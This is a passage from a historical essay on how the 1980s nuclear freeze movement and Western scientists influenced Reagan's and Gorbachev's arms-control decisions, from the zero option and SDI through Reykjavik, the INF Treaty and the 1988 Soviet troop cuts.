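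### The zero option

In *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (1981), a speech to the National Press Club on 18 November, Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. He would cancel the 572 American missiles that NATO planned to station in Western Europe, beginning in 1983, if the Soviet Union gave up its own intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev later accepted the idea, which became the basis of the INF Treaty.

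Few of the officials who prepared the offer expected that. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan* describes the argument inside the government during 1981. West European leaders, facing street protests, wanted the Americans to negotiate. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, called this "blackmail", while Secretary of State Alexander Haig thought talks were necessary to keep the allies' support. In May, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan agreed to talks. Perle then proposed the zero option as the American position. Haig objected that the Soviet Union would never accept it. According to Perle, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger at first feared that the Soviets might accept, because he wanted the missiles in Europe. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, later called the proposal "a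 formula for stalemate", and the directive that adopted it gave American negotiators no fallback.

On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leader of the campaign for European Nuclear Disarmament. He told her with a chuckle that the administration had got the idea from the protesters' banners, which said "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". The administration could have borrowed the slogan, since the documents in the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* include a 1980 pamphlet from the campaign entitled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*. But Burt was joking, and his department had lost the argument to Perle, so his remark is poor evidence of where Perle found the idea.

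Reagan's memoir is better evidence that the protests mattered. He wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and mentioned the thousands of people in the streets. Lettow thinks the offer grew out of Reagan's sincere wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, and this may also be true. Perle could have designed the proposal so that the Soviets would refuse it, and Reagan could still have put it forward hoping they would accept.

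### The White House campaign against the freeze

Until the end of 1981, the administration worried more about protest in Europe than at home. That changed when Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution in March 1982. In April, William Clark, who had succeeded Allen, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) describes how Clark helped set up the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group in response. The group aimed to keep worried citizens from becoming activists by persuading them that the president's policy was the best answer to their fear.

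McFarlane set quotas for the officials he sent out to speak against the freeze. He told Wittner, a Boston Review contributor, that he had required everyone in the room, and all their deputies, to make at least four appearances in thirty days. In each city they were to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on a talk show. The speaking campaign went on for about a year.

In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar describes memos he found in the Reagan Library in which White House staff discussed what these speakers should say. On 16 April 1982 Red Cavaney warned that the movement would be very hard to neutralise completely. He advised against mocking its supporters, since their beliefs might have deep moral roots, and suggested working through the media and friendly think tanks. James Cicconi argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language"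 to co-opt any significant part of the movement. Reagan had already endorsed the rival Jackson-Warner resolution, which used such language.

The campaign also extended to the states and the churches. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office that dealt with outside groups, created a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" before that state's referendum. When the Catholic bishops prepared a letter condemning the arms race, an unsigned memo that circulated in the administration recommended dividing them by raising abortion. Some conservatives thought all this conceded too much. Terry Dolan, who led a conservative fundraising committee, complained in July 1982 that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

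Dolan exaggerated, but the movement did change the administration's timetable. In a speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982, Reagan proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Santese connects the proposal to the group's first recommendations and points out that Reagan made it before completing the build-up he thought he needed in order to negotiate from strength. This is some of the best evidence that pressure at home affected his actions.

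None of the officials whose memos Maar and Santese quote suggested telling the public that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. They wanted him to show concern about nuclear war, which was a safer message. Most of them probably did not know his real view or did not take it seriously.

In December 1982 Helen Caldicott, the prominent antinuclear activist and Australian doctor who had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, met Reagan and argued with him. His daughter Patti Davis, who was active in the movement, had arranged the meeting. In an interview, the historian Stephanie Freeman says that Reagan later brought up Caldicott in National Security Council meetings on arms control (Johnson 2024, *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman*). Freeman says he was dismayed that people were backing a strategy he considered dangerous, and felt he had to prove the merits of his own.

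### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its debate on the freeze. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and said the programme could open the way to "eliminating the weapons themselves". Two weeks earlier he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

Lettow and Santese give different accounts of why Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Lettow emphasises that the idea was Reagan's own. Reagan obtained support from the National Security Council staff and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and kept the State and Defense Departments out of the process because he expected them to obstruct it. A very small group drafted the announcement under his supervision. None of his advisers shared his belief that SDI would lead to a world without nuclear weapons. Shultz and the arms control negotiator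 Paul Nitze later hoped to trade it for Soviet arms cuts, while Pentagon officials wanted to build it and keep the American arsenal too.

Santese, following the journalist Frances FitzGerald, sees the speech as an attempt to co-opt the movement. The House was about to vote on the freeze and Congress on the MX, and Reagan's popularity seemed to be falling. His new language also matched the guidelines that Clark's group had discussed a year before. People around him had noticed the political use of missile defence. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. But Santese infers Reagan's motive from his words and timing, and she cites no official who said that the White House chose the date because of the freeze. The protests may well explain why Reagan announced a missile defence that month, in terms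 so close to the movement's own, but they cannot explain why he wanted one, since he had wanted one for sixteen years.

SDI was difficult for the movement to fight. Freeze leaders warned about it in their fact sheets but held no public events against it in 1983, because it was only a research programme and they thought it too abstract to bring people out. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then turned to SDI. The movement had serious objections to SDI, including that a defence could start an arms race in space and break the limits in the ABM Treaty. But these objections also made it harder for the movement to see that Reagan meant what he said about SDI's purpose.

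### From the scares of 1983 to the January speech

Relations with Moscow worsened that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In October Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Military officers then briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practised moving to nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it did not intend one. The first American missiles reached West Germany a few days later, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the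 talks on intermediate-range weapons.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. He said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war, and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, had drafted most of the speech and looked for things Moscow could accept. Reagan wrote the ending by hand, a story in which a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, meet an American couple, Jim and Sally.

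The speech was also a publicity exercise. The Reagan Library (1984) holds the staff's plans for television appearances, briefings for selected columnists and a day-by-day checklist of follow-up. Matlock and other officials insisted that they had meant Soviet leaders to take the speech seriously, and the publicity plans do not contradict this. Not all of the staff shared Reagan's enthusiasm for abolition. In a memo on another draft speech, also in the Reagan Library, one official listed the call to abolish nuclear weapons among its "vague appeals" and warned that it would look like electioneering.

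It was an election year, and Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability." As late as early August, he thought Walter Mondale could win. In September, after Mondale attacked Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader, the White House received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with great ceremony. Reagan took Gromyko aside and told him that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The meeting was useful for the campaign, but Reagan had no electoral need to make this private remark, which Gromyko was very unlikely to repeat to American voters.

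### Reykjavik, October 1986

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Most American security officials were dismayed when Reagan welcomed the idea. Shultz told his department's arms control group that he knew many of them opposed abolition, "but the president of the United States doesn't agree with you". In September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan suggesting a quick meeting, and they chose Reykjavik, Iceland.

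The Americans went to Reykjavik expecting to prepare for a later summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains papers from both sides. In Shultz's briefing book, the best likely result was a limit on missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. An expert on the National Security Council staff predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" on the same day that Gorbachev told his own team his ultimate goal was to get rid of all nuclear weapons.

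Gorbachev opened on 11 October by offering to halve all strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if both sides agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. According to the Office of the Historian, Reagan discussed the offer at the American embassy with a group that included Shultz, Nitze and Perle, and gave instructions for negotiations that evening. Experts from the two sides then worked through the night. Nitze's team largely kept to American proposals from January, although the leaders' discussion had already gone beyond them.

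By the last session, on the afternoon of 12 October, each side had a text on the table. The American record, the U.S. Department of State's *Cold War* (1986), gives both. They agreed on staying in the ABM Treaty for ten years and differed as follows:

| | American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, including bombers |
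| Work on defences in those ten years | Research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permits | Research and testing in laboratories only, with no tests in space |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise | The two sides negotiate a solution |

The second row mattered because the United States was strong in bombers, and its own text would have let it keep them. Gorbachev asked why the American text covered all strategic arms in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the next five. Reagan answered that he had thought the Soviets were mainly interested in missiles. After some confusion about categories, he said it would be fine with him "if we eliminated all nuclear weapons". Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement so that Gorbachev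 could sign it in the United States.

Lettow describes the exchange as Reagan proposing abolition and Gorbachev accepting. It is more casual in the transcript. Reagan reached the idea while trying to sort out a misunderstanding, and nobody discussed inspection or the weapons of Britain, France and China. The exchange did take place, however. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the American notes with the Soviet transcript and found no direct contradictions.

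Gorbachev then returned to missile defence. He would sign only if the text confined the work to laboratories, because otherwise the United States could use the ten years to develop a space-based system while the Soviet Union gave up its missiles. Reagan said the treaty had always had a looser reading, which allowed tests outside the laboratory. He had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and right-wing critics at home were already "kicking his brains out". He offered to share the system and admitted it might prove too expensive to build. Finally he asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, saying people in Moscow would call him a dummy and not a leader, and the meeting ended.

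Reagan and Gorbachev had failed to agree on how to test a missile defence that neither side's text would have allowed anyone to deploy for ten years. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat such a defence cheaply with decoys and extra warheads, so he probably overestimated the danger. Reagan could have confined SDI to laboratory work for a decade without ending it. But the Soviet side had no good reason to rely on his promise to share the technology, because so many of his own officials opposed sharing it.

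By 30 October Gorbachev and his colleagues were discussing a new position that would allow tests in the air and on the ground, but still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say that Gorbachev had "largely accepted" Reagan's formula. This slightly overstates the change, because tests in space were what had worried him most. The Reagan administration was already moving away from the agreement. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on the follow-up to Reykjavik that kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs then warned that even the smaller goal would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

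### Pressure, conviction or fear

Wittner's case that protest changed policy has four premises:

1. In 1981 the administration had little interest in arms control, whatever Reagan privately felt about nuclear weapons.
2. Protest then endangered things that the administration wanted: money for the MX, the missiles in Europe and a second term.
3. To protect them, officials softened their language and made offers that they would not otherwise have made.
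4. Having made those offers in public, they could not easily withdraw them when Gorbachev accepted.

Maar broadly agrees about the United States. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in 1998 that protest can also work indirectly, by shifting alliances in Congress and giving officials new ideas to use.

Officials' writings from the time support the first three premises well for 1981 to 1984. At the end of 1982, Shultz warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand the political pressure against the missiles without reasonable American offers. By March 1983, he had persuaded Reagan to propose equal numbers of missiles on each side. After the 1984 election, he warned that Congress would not pay for important weapons "without meaningful negotiations". Years later, he and Frank Carlucci, another senior official, said that the difficulty of deploying the MX had pushed them towards an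 agreement on long-range weapons. The freeze was only one cause of that difficulty.

Public pressure can explain why Reagan's administration negotiated, but it doesn't explain well how far he was willing to go. He made his most radical offer in 1986, when the freeze campaign was well past its peak and he could not run again. No protest movement had demanded that he eliminate ballistic missiles in ten years, and at Reykjavik the critics he complained about were on the right.

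Lettow's explanation starts from Reagan's beliefs:

1. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945.
2. He thought that an arms race would force the Soviet Union to agree to deep cuts.
3. He had enough control over his administration to carry out this strategy.
4. The agreements came when the conditions he had been waiting for were in place, including a Soviet leader who would bargain.

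The evidence for Lettow's first two premises is strong, but the third is the most open to challenge. Maar cites the biographer Lou Cannon, who thought that Reagan was content to be "a performer rather than a policymaker" in nuclear diplomacy. SDI is a clear counterexample to this view, since Reagan forced it past most of his government. But Perle designed the zero option, and officials dropped abolition from the follow-up to Reykjavik within weeks. Lettow's fourth premise does not fit well with the events of May 1982, when Reagan announced the talks on long-range weapons well before his build-up was complete. The theory is also hard to test, because Lettow counts both a new missile and an offer to scrap missiles as steps towards abolition.

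The political scientist Beth Fischer proposed the third explanation in her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*. She argued that American policy turned in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so his reforms could not have caused the change. In her account, the events of the previous autumn convinced Reagan that a nuclear war could start by accident, and he personally redirected policy to prevent one. The diary entries support her claim that he was shaken, and the January speech was plainly different in tone from the speeches of early 1983.

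But much of the change in policy had begun before the scare. Lettow cites directives from 1982 and early 1983 that made negotiation with the Soviet Union an administration objective. In February 1983 Shultz brought the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to the White House for a private talk with Reagan. When Matlock joined the staff, months before the January speech, colleagues told him that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate". The Office of the Historian's official volume (2021), which begins in January 1983, traces a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow that included arms control. The scare probably made Reagan more anxious to get through to Soviet leaders, but he had already decided to talk to them. The effects of fear and protest are also hard to separate, because the movement had helped create the public mood in which a television network would make *The Day After*.

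Recent work tends to combine these explanations. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, treats protesters and the two leaders as different kinds of nuclear abolitionist, who together moved the superpowers from limiting weapons to reducing them. She thinks Reagan paid attention to activists because he shared their aim, even when he rejected their proposals. Maar's 2022 book *Freeze!* cites further White House records as evidence of the movement's influence. The peace researcher David Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, agrees with Maar's main argument but thinks Maar exaggerates how much Mondale's defeat damaged the movement. Cortright was a leader of the antinuclear movement, so he is not a neutral judge.

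In *Dreams for a Decade*, a review of Freeman's book, Luke Griffith (2025) argues that she gives activists too much credit. He notes that the administration rejected the freeze, put the missiles into Europe and then gave them up in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles that threatened NATO's bases. This is a fair objection to the claim that activists got their policy adopted, but a weaker one to the claim that the movement affected when the administration negotiated and what it offered. Griffith also says the administration never wavered from the zero option, whereas Wittner says Reagan shelved it in March 1983. Both overstate the case, since Reagan offered equal numbers as an interim step and kept zero as the eventual goal.

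Without the protests, the Reagan administration would probably have started negotiating later and might never have offered the zero option. The discussion of abolition at Reykjavik most likely depended on Reagan's own conviction. Faced with the same protests, a president who believed in nuclear deterrence would probably still have held talks, but without any discussion of abolition.

### What the movement could have done differently

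The freeze campaign spent four years fighting a president who shared its long-term goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. The campaign wanted to stop the arms race first and reduce arsenals later, while Reagan wanted to win the race, or come close enough that the Soviet Union would give up its weapons. The disagreement mattered because if Reagan was wrong about how the Soviets would respond, his plan would have left both countries with more weapons and less time to think in a crisis.

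Activists could not have read the secret minutes, but Reagan expressed his hope publicly from March 1983. He mentioned eliminating nuclear weapons in the SDI speech that month and in January 1984, and in his 1985 inaugural address he spoke of their "total elimination". Activists reasonably took this as propaganda, because his staff were using antinuclear language to weaken them. But they missed that the president and his staff could have different motives for using the same words.

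If the campaign had believed Reagan, it could have tried to hold him to abolition. It could have welcomed abolition as the official aim of the United States and asked for a date, a first step and a plan for inspection. It could have spent less effort calling SDI a fraud and more on what the country should do with it while the missiles were being cut. For example, it could have demanded that all testing stay within the strict reading of the ABM Treaty for ten years, which was close to what Gorbachev asked for at Reykjavik. Reagan told Gorbachev that conceding this would badly hurt him at home. If a visible group of Americans had promised to support him if he conceded, the risk might have looked smaller, although he would have had reason to doubt a promise from people who had just campaigned for Mondale.

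The movement also had ways of reaching Reagan that it hardly used. Both of his daughters supported the freeze referendum in California, and his friend Billy Graham, the evangelist, often spoke in favour of the freeze. Graham could have told him that a freeze might be a step towards the abolition Reagan wanted. Some other evangelicals dismissed Graham as a Soviet dupe, but Reagan could not easily have done so. Private persuasion might still have failed, since Reagan had listened to Caldicott and come away more determined to prove her wrong.

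Activists would have been mistaken to trust Reagan to deliver abolition. If they had stopped opposing the MX missile because he was an abolitionist, they would have given up the pressure in Congress that Shultz was using to argue for negotiations. They would also have been relying on a goal that almost nobody else in the government shared. In late 1986 the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, weakened Reagan and forced out his national security adviser, John Poindexter, who had been trying to keep the bureaucracy working on eliminating ballistic missiles. Poindexter's successor was not interested in abolition.

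## Gorbachev's new thinking and its Western contacts

Ronald Reagan could rarely get his officials to act on his wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, had far more control over his government. He was also unusually willing to take ideas from foreigners, including American and European disarmament campaigners whose own governments largely ignored them. These campaigners had no votes in the Soviet Union, so they could influence him directly only by persuading him, giving practical help or supporting what he already wanted to do.

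### What new thinking meant

New thinking was Gorbachev's doctrine that security in the nuclear age had to be shared and achieved by political means. In his report to the Party Congress in February 1986, he said that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. A country that frightens its opponent gives the opponent a reason to build more weapons, and so becomes less safe. That May he told senior Foreign Ministry staff that nobody could win a nuclear war or an arms race. His 1987 book on new thinking put the interests of all humanity above those of any class, which contradicted a basic teaching of Soviet communism.

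The military part of the doctrine was "reasonable sufficiency". Earlier Soviet leaders had wanted to match the American arsenal whatever the expense, partly because they remembered how unprepared the country had been when Germany invaded in 1941. Under reasonable sufficiency, the Soviet Union needed only enough forces to defend itself, so it could accept a treaty that cut its own forces by more than the other side's. Many officials disliked this. Boris Ponomarev, the veteran head of the party's international department, said in private, "Let the Americans change their thinking."

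The historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in Boston Review, notes that Gorbachev had made his career in agriculture and came to nuclear policy late. He never learned much about the weapons, and during a simulated attack he refused to order a counterstrike "even for training purposes". The political scientist Jack Snyder (1988), writing while Gorbachev was still in office, gave a less personal explanation. He argued that Gorbachev's economic reforms required cheaper military policies and stable relations with the West, and that new thinking justified both. These explanations are compatible, but neither accounts for where the particular ideas came from.

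### How outside ideas reached Moscow

Some of the Western contacts came through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which urged people to "learn to think in a new way" about war. The American physicist Frank von Hippel suggests in *Citizen Scientist* (2019), an interview with Tomoko Kurokawa, that the phrase "new thinking" refers to this manifesto. Two senior Soviet physicists who attended Pugwash later argued at home for the ABM Treaty of 1972.

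Doctors had their own channel to the Soviet leadership through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Its co-presidents were Bernard Lown, an American, and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet doctor who treated the Kremlin's leaders and could therefore talk to them.

The idea of common security came mainly from Western Europe. In 1980 Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, set up an international commission on disarmament. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, persuaded it that in the nuclear age a country can be secure only together with its opponent, and the commission published this argument in 1982. The commission's Soviet member, Georgy Arbatov, ran the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada, and he later advised Gorbachev. Gorbachev told the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt that new thinking drew partly on the commission's proposals.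 He was flattering a Social Democrat whose support he wanted, but the two sets of ideas are very similar.

The best-documented route ran through Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Around 1980 he helped review a Soviet plan to put missile interceptors in orbit, which the government rejected as too costly and vulnerable (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *An appreciation*). When Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Velikhov formed a Committee of Soviet Scientists and appealed to colleagues abroad. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, wrote back. That November the two flew to Moscow for the first in a series of exchanges. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and then became a close adviser (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end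 the Cold War*).

The Americans had been lucky. Von Hippel had never heard of Gorbachev before 1985 and didn't know that Velikhov was advising him. He also suspects that the Soviet scientists thought his title, chairman of the FAS, made him the chairman of all American scientists, though the group had only a few thousand paying members.

Much of this history comes from participants, who have reason to remember their contribution as large. Soviet documents confirm some of their claims, but others have only one witness.

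### The test moratorium and the American monitors

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said he would resume them at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too. Lown had called for "a unique initiative" in a speech to IPPNW the year before. Abrams (2001), reviewing the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, credits groups such as IPPNW and Pugwash with part of the moratorium and says that it did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. But Nikita Khrushchev had also halted tests unilaterally in 1958, so Gorbachev did not need to get the idea from foreigners.

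The Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and refused to join. Officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could check. Von Hippel found three candidates and took them to Moscow in May 1986:

- Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, could not monitor the moratorium unless the United States joined it.
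- A seismologist from the US Geological Survey was willing, but the Reagan administration would not let his agency take part.
- The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was free to act. Thomas Cochran, who worked there, had a plan for seismic stations near both countries' test sites.

The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. On 9 July its seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, where they set up their instruments less than 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

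According to von Hippel, Velikhov told him that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed letting foreigners in without an American concession. After the meeting, Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand, and von Hippel and colleagues write elsewhere that Velikhov sought government approval before signing the agreement with the NRDC. Perhaps he had permission from some officials but not from the Politburo. If the story is roughly true, the project survived because Velikhov, an adviser, took a risk Gorbachev was about to avoid.

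In the same month von Hippel used an overhead projector to give Gorbachev a lecture on detecting nuclear tests. American opponents of a test ban had argued that the Soviet Union could hide an explosion behind an earthquake. Von Hippel showed a seismic recording that seemed to contain only an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. Once seismologists filtered out the low frequencies, where the earthquake was strongest, a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan stood out. Gorbachev was reserved, but *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page.

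In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree, and Congress passed no binding moratorium until 1992. Gorbachev extended his own halt repeatedly, then let testing resume in February 1987 after eighteen months without an American concession. The monitoring had a more lasting effect. It gave congressional supporters of a test ban an answer to the charge that the Soviets would cheat, and it set a precedent for Soviet openness. In 1987 Velikhov took American members of Congress to a radar in Siberia that the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation.

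Evangelista credits the transnational disarmament movement for the idea of the Soviet testing moratorium and "especially for its continuation". The evidence is stronger for the continuation. By then, foreign scientists were working in Kazakhstan and meeting Gorbachev in Moscow, so resuming tests would have embarrassed him in front of the audience he was trying to win over.

### Missiles in Europe without a deal on SDI

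At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused any missile cuts unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Zubok thinks an offer on intermediate-range missiles alone would have succeeded. But linking the two was popular at home. When the Politburo discussed the summit, even officials who had favoured separate talks said Gorbachev had been right.

In February 1987 people with very different politics told the Soviet side to drop the package. According to the National Security Archive (2019), one group of American visitors, which included former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, said the package was blocking progress and that the two governments should negotiate each issue separately.

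The campaigners were giving similar advice. On 11 February Stone and von Hippel visited Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the country's best-known dissident, whom Gorbachev had recently let return from internal exile. Stone thought the Soviet Union should ignore SDI, which it could defeat cheaply, and accept the deep cuts on offer. Sakharov had already reached the same view. The KGB recorded the conversation, and its chairman sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages about the balance of forces.

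Three days later Sakharov made the argument in public, at an international scientists' forum Velikhov had organised. He compared a space defence to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Velikhov had been telling Gorbachev much the same in private, and Soviet designers had estimated that countermeasures would cost a tenth as much as SDI. At the end of the month Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

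Von Hippel and colleagues say that Sakharov's speech helped persuade the Politburo. It may have, but Sakharov asked for more than Gorbachev gave. He wanted deep cuts in long-range weapons with no conditions on SDI, and in February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the SDI condition only for intermediate-range missiles. Evangelista's 1995 article, *The paradox of state strength*, cites the memoirs of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, on the later disagreement over long-range weapons. In December 1987 Akhromeyev still insisted on the condition for these weapons, while Shevardnadze was ready to give it up. Kissinger's advice was at least as close to Gorbachev's decision as Sakharov's, and Kissinger did not belong to any peace movement, so the decision is weak evidence for the influence of campaigners in particular.

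Separating the issues was the first of several Soviet concessions. In April 1987 Gorbachev and Shevardnadze also agreed to destroy the SS-23, a new missile whose tested range of 450 kilometres put it outside the talks. Military leaders were shocked and accused Shevardnadze of misleading Gorbachev about their views. Gorbachev sent one of the critics to command the Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to force out his defence minister, and by the end of 1988 he had replaced the whole top level of the armed forces.

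Zubok writes that Gorbachev's disarmament policy faced "no serious domestic counter-forces", which seems to contradict von Hippel's story about the Politburo. But Zubok also describes many objections to inspections and unequal cuts. Most Soviet leaders probably supported disarmament in general and resisted particular concessions, but they couldn't stop Gorbachev from making them.

NATO's foreign ministers accepted the plan that summer, according to *Milestones*, the State Department's official history. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Von Hippel recalls that nuclear policy officials in Washington were furious that the Soviet Union had accepted the zero option. The treaty required the Soviet Union to make much larger cuts and allowed inspectors into both countries. Neither side had to destroy its warheads, because American officials thought checking this would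 be too intrusive.

### The troop cuts of December 1988

NATO justified its nuclear weapons in Europe partly by citing the Soviet Union's larger number of tanks. Several West European researchers wanted to remove this justification through non-offensive defence, in which each side would keep weapons that could stop an invading army and give up most of those it would need to invade. The side with more tanks would have more to scrap, but it could still gain because both sides would feel safer.

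Three of these researchers, Anders Boserup, Robert Neild and Albrecht von Müller, presented the idea at the February 1987 forum. Von Hippel then reported the scientists' conclusions to Gorbachev. In the car to the Kremlin, Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of Arbatov's institute, had urged von Hippel to say more about non-offensive defence and helped him draft what he told Gorbachev about it.

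In May 1987 Randall Forsberg, whose "Call" had launched the American freeze campaign, took a group to Moscow. Talks on conventional forces in Europe had made little progress since they began in 1973, and the group suggested that the Soviet Union break the deadlock by withdrawing 1,000 tanks on its own. In October von Hippel and the three Europeans wrote to Gorbachev, proposing equal limits on tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery, set well below what the weaker side then had. Gorbachev replied that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem". Von Hippel was pleased but assumed that somebody else had written the reply.

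*Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) describes the work of another researcher, Lutz Unterseher, who was based at home in Bonn. In January 1987 an attaché at the Soviet embassy invited Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. The attaché turned out to work for the KGB. Unterseher handed the papers over anyway, since he had used only public sources and wanted Moscow to read them. The papers were unusually practical, with details of military units, weapons and costs.

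Knight, who later worked with Unterseher, thinks either Kokoshin or Lev Mendelevich, a senior Soviet diplomat, had asked for the papers. He can't tell which, and he found no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev. Evangelista interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher had particularly influenced him. Kokoshin and General Valentin Larionov also revived the defensive theories of Alexander Svechin, a Soviet general of the 1920s. Knight sees this revival as good politics, because many Soviet officers had fought Germany and would have distrusted a German plan.

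On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for river crossings and assault landings, and the remaining forces would be reorganised for defence. The army had begun resisting much earlier. When Akhromeyev presented a draft defensive doctrine to the General Staff's academy, soon after Reykjavik, there were muffled "cries of treason". Gorbachev cleared the details of the UN speech with Shevardnadze and a few other allies, but Knight could not establish how many members of the Politburo saw them in advance.

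The withdrawal opened the way to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Von Hippel says it followed the October 1987 letter almost exactly. The outside research explains the form of the 1988 cuts, especially the choice of tank divisions and crossing units, better than it explains why Gorbachev made cuts at all, since he had been looking for ways to reduce military spending from the start.

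### Evangelista on access and state structure

It is surprising that a few foreign scientists could affect the security policy of such a secretive state. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, and in his 1995 article, argues that the secrecy and central control worked in their favour once they had a way in. His argument has four steps:

1. A centralised state has few points of entry. Soviet officials decided who could meet foreigners, and an idea had little effect unless it reached the top.
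2. Once the leader adopted an idea, almost nobody could block it. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature, and the armed forces obeyed the party.
3. Outsiders with a route to a receptive leader could therefore change policy faster in the Soviet Union than in a democracy.
4. When Soviet politics opened up after 1989, the same outsiders could promote their ideas more freely. But their opponents could too, and the leader could no longer impose a decision, so the outsiders achieved less.

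The history of common security supports the first step. Arbatov brought the idea back to the Soviet Union in 1982, but it had no visible effect on Soviet policy until a new leader who wanted it took power.

The seismic project is a good test of the third step, because the same people attempted it in both countries. In the Soviet Union, they had an agreement in May 1986 and instruments in place by July. In the United States, middle- and low-level officials handled each permit under ordinary rules. Export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, but visas for the Soviet scientists caused trouble, and the Soviet team reached Nevada about two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. Congress also acted slowly. Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the House floor within a month, but a binding law took six more years.

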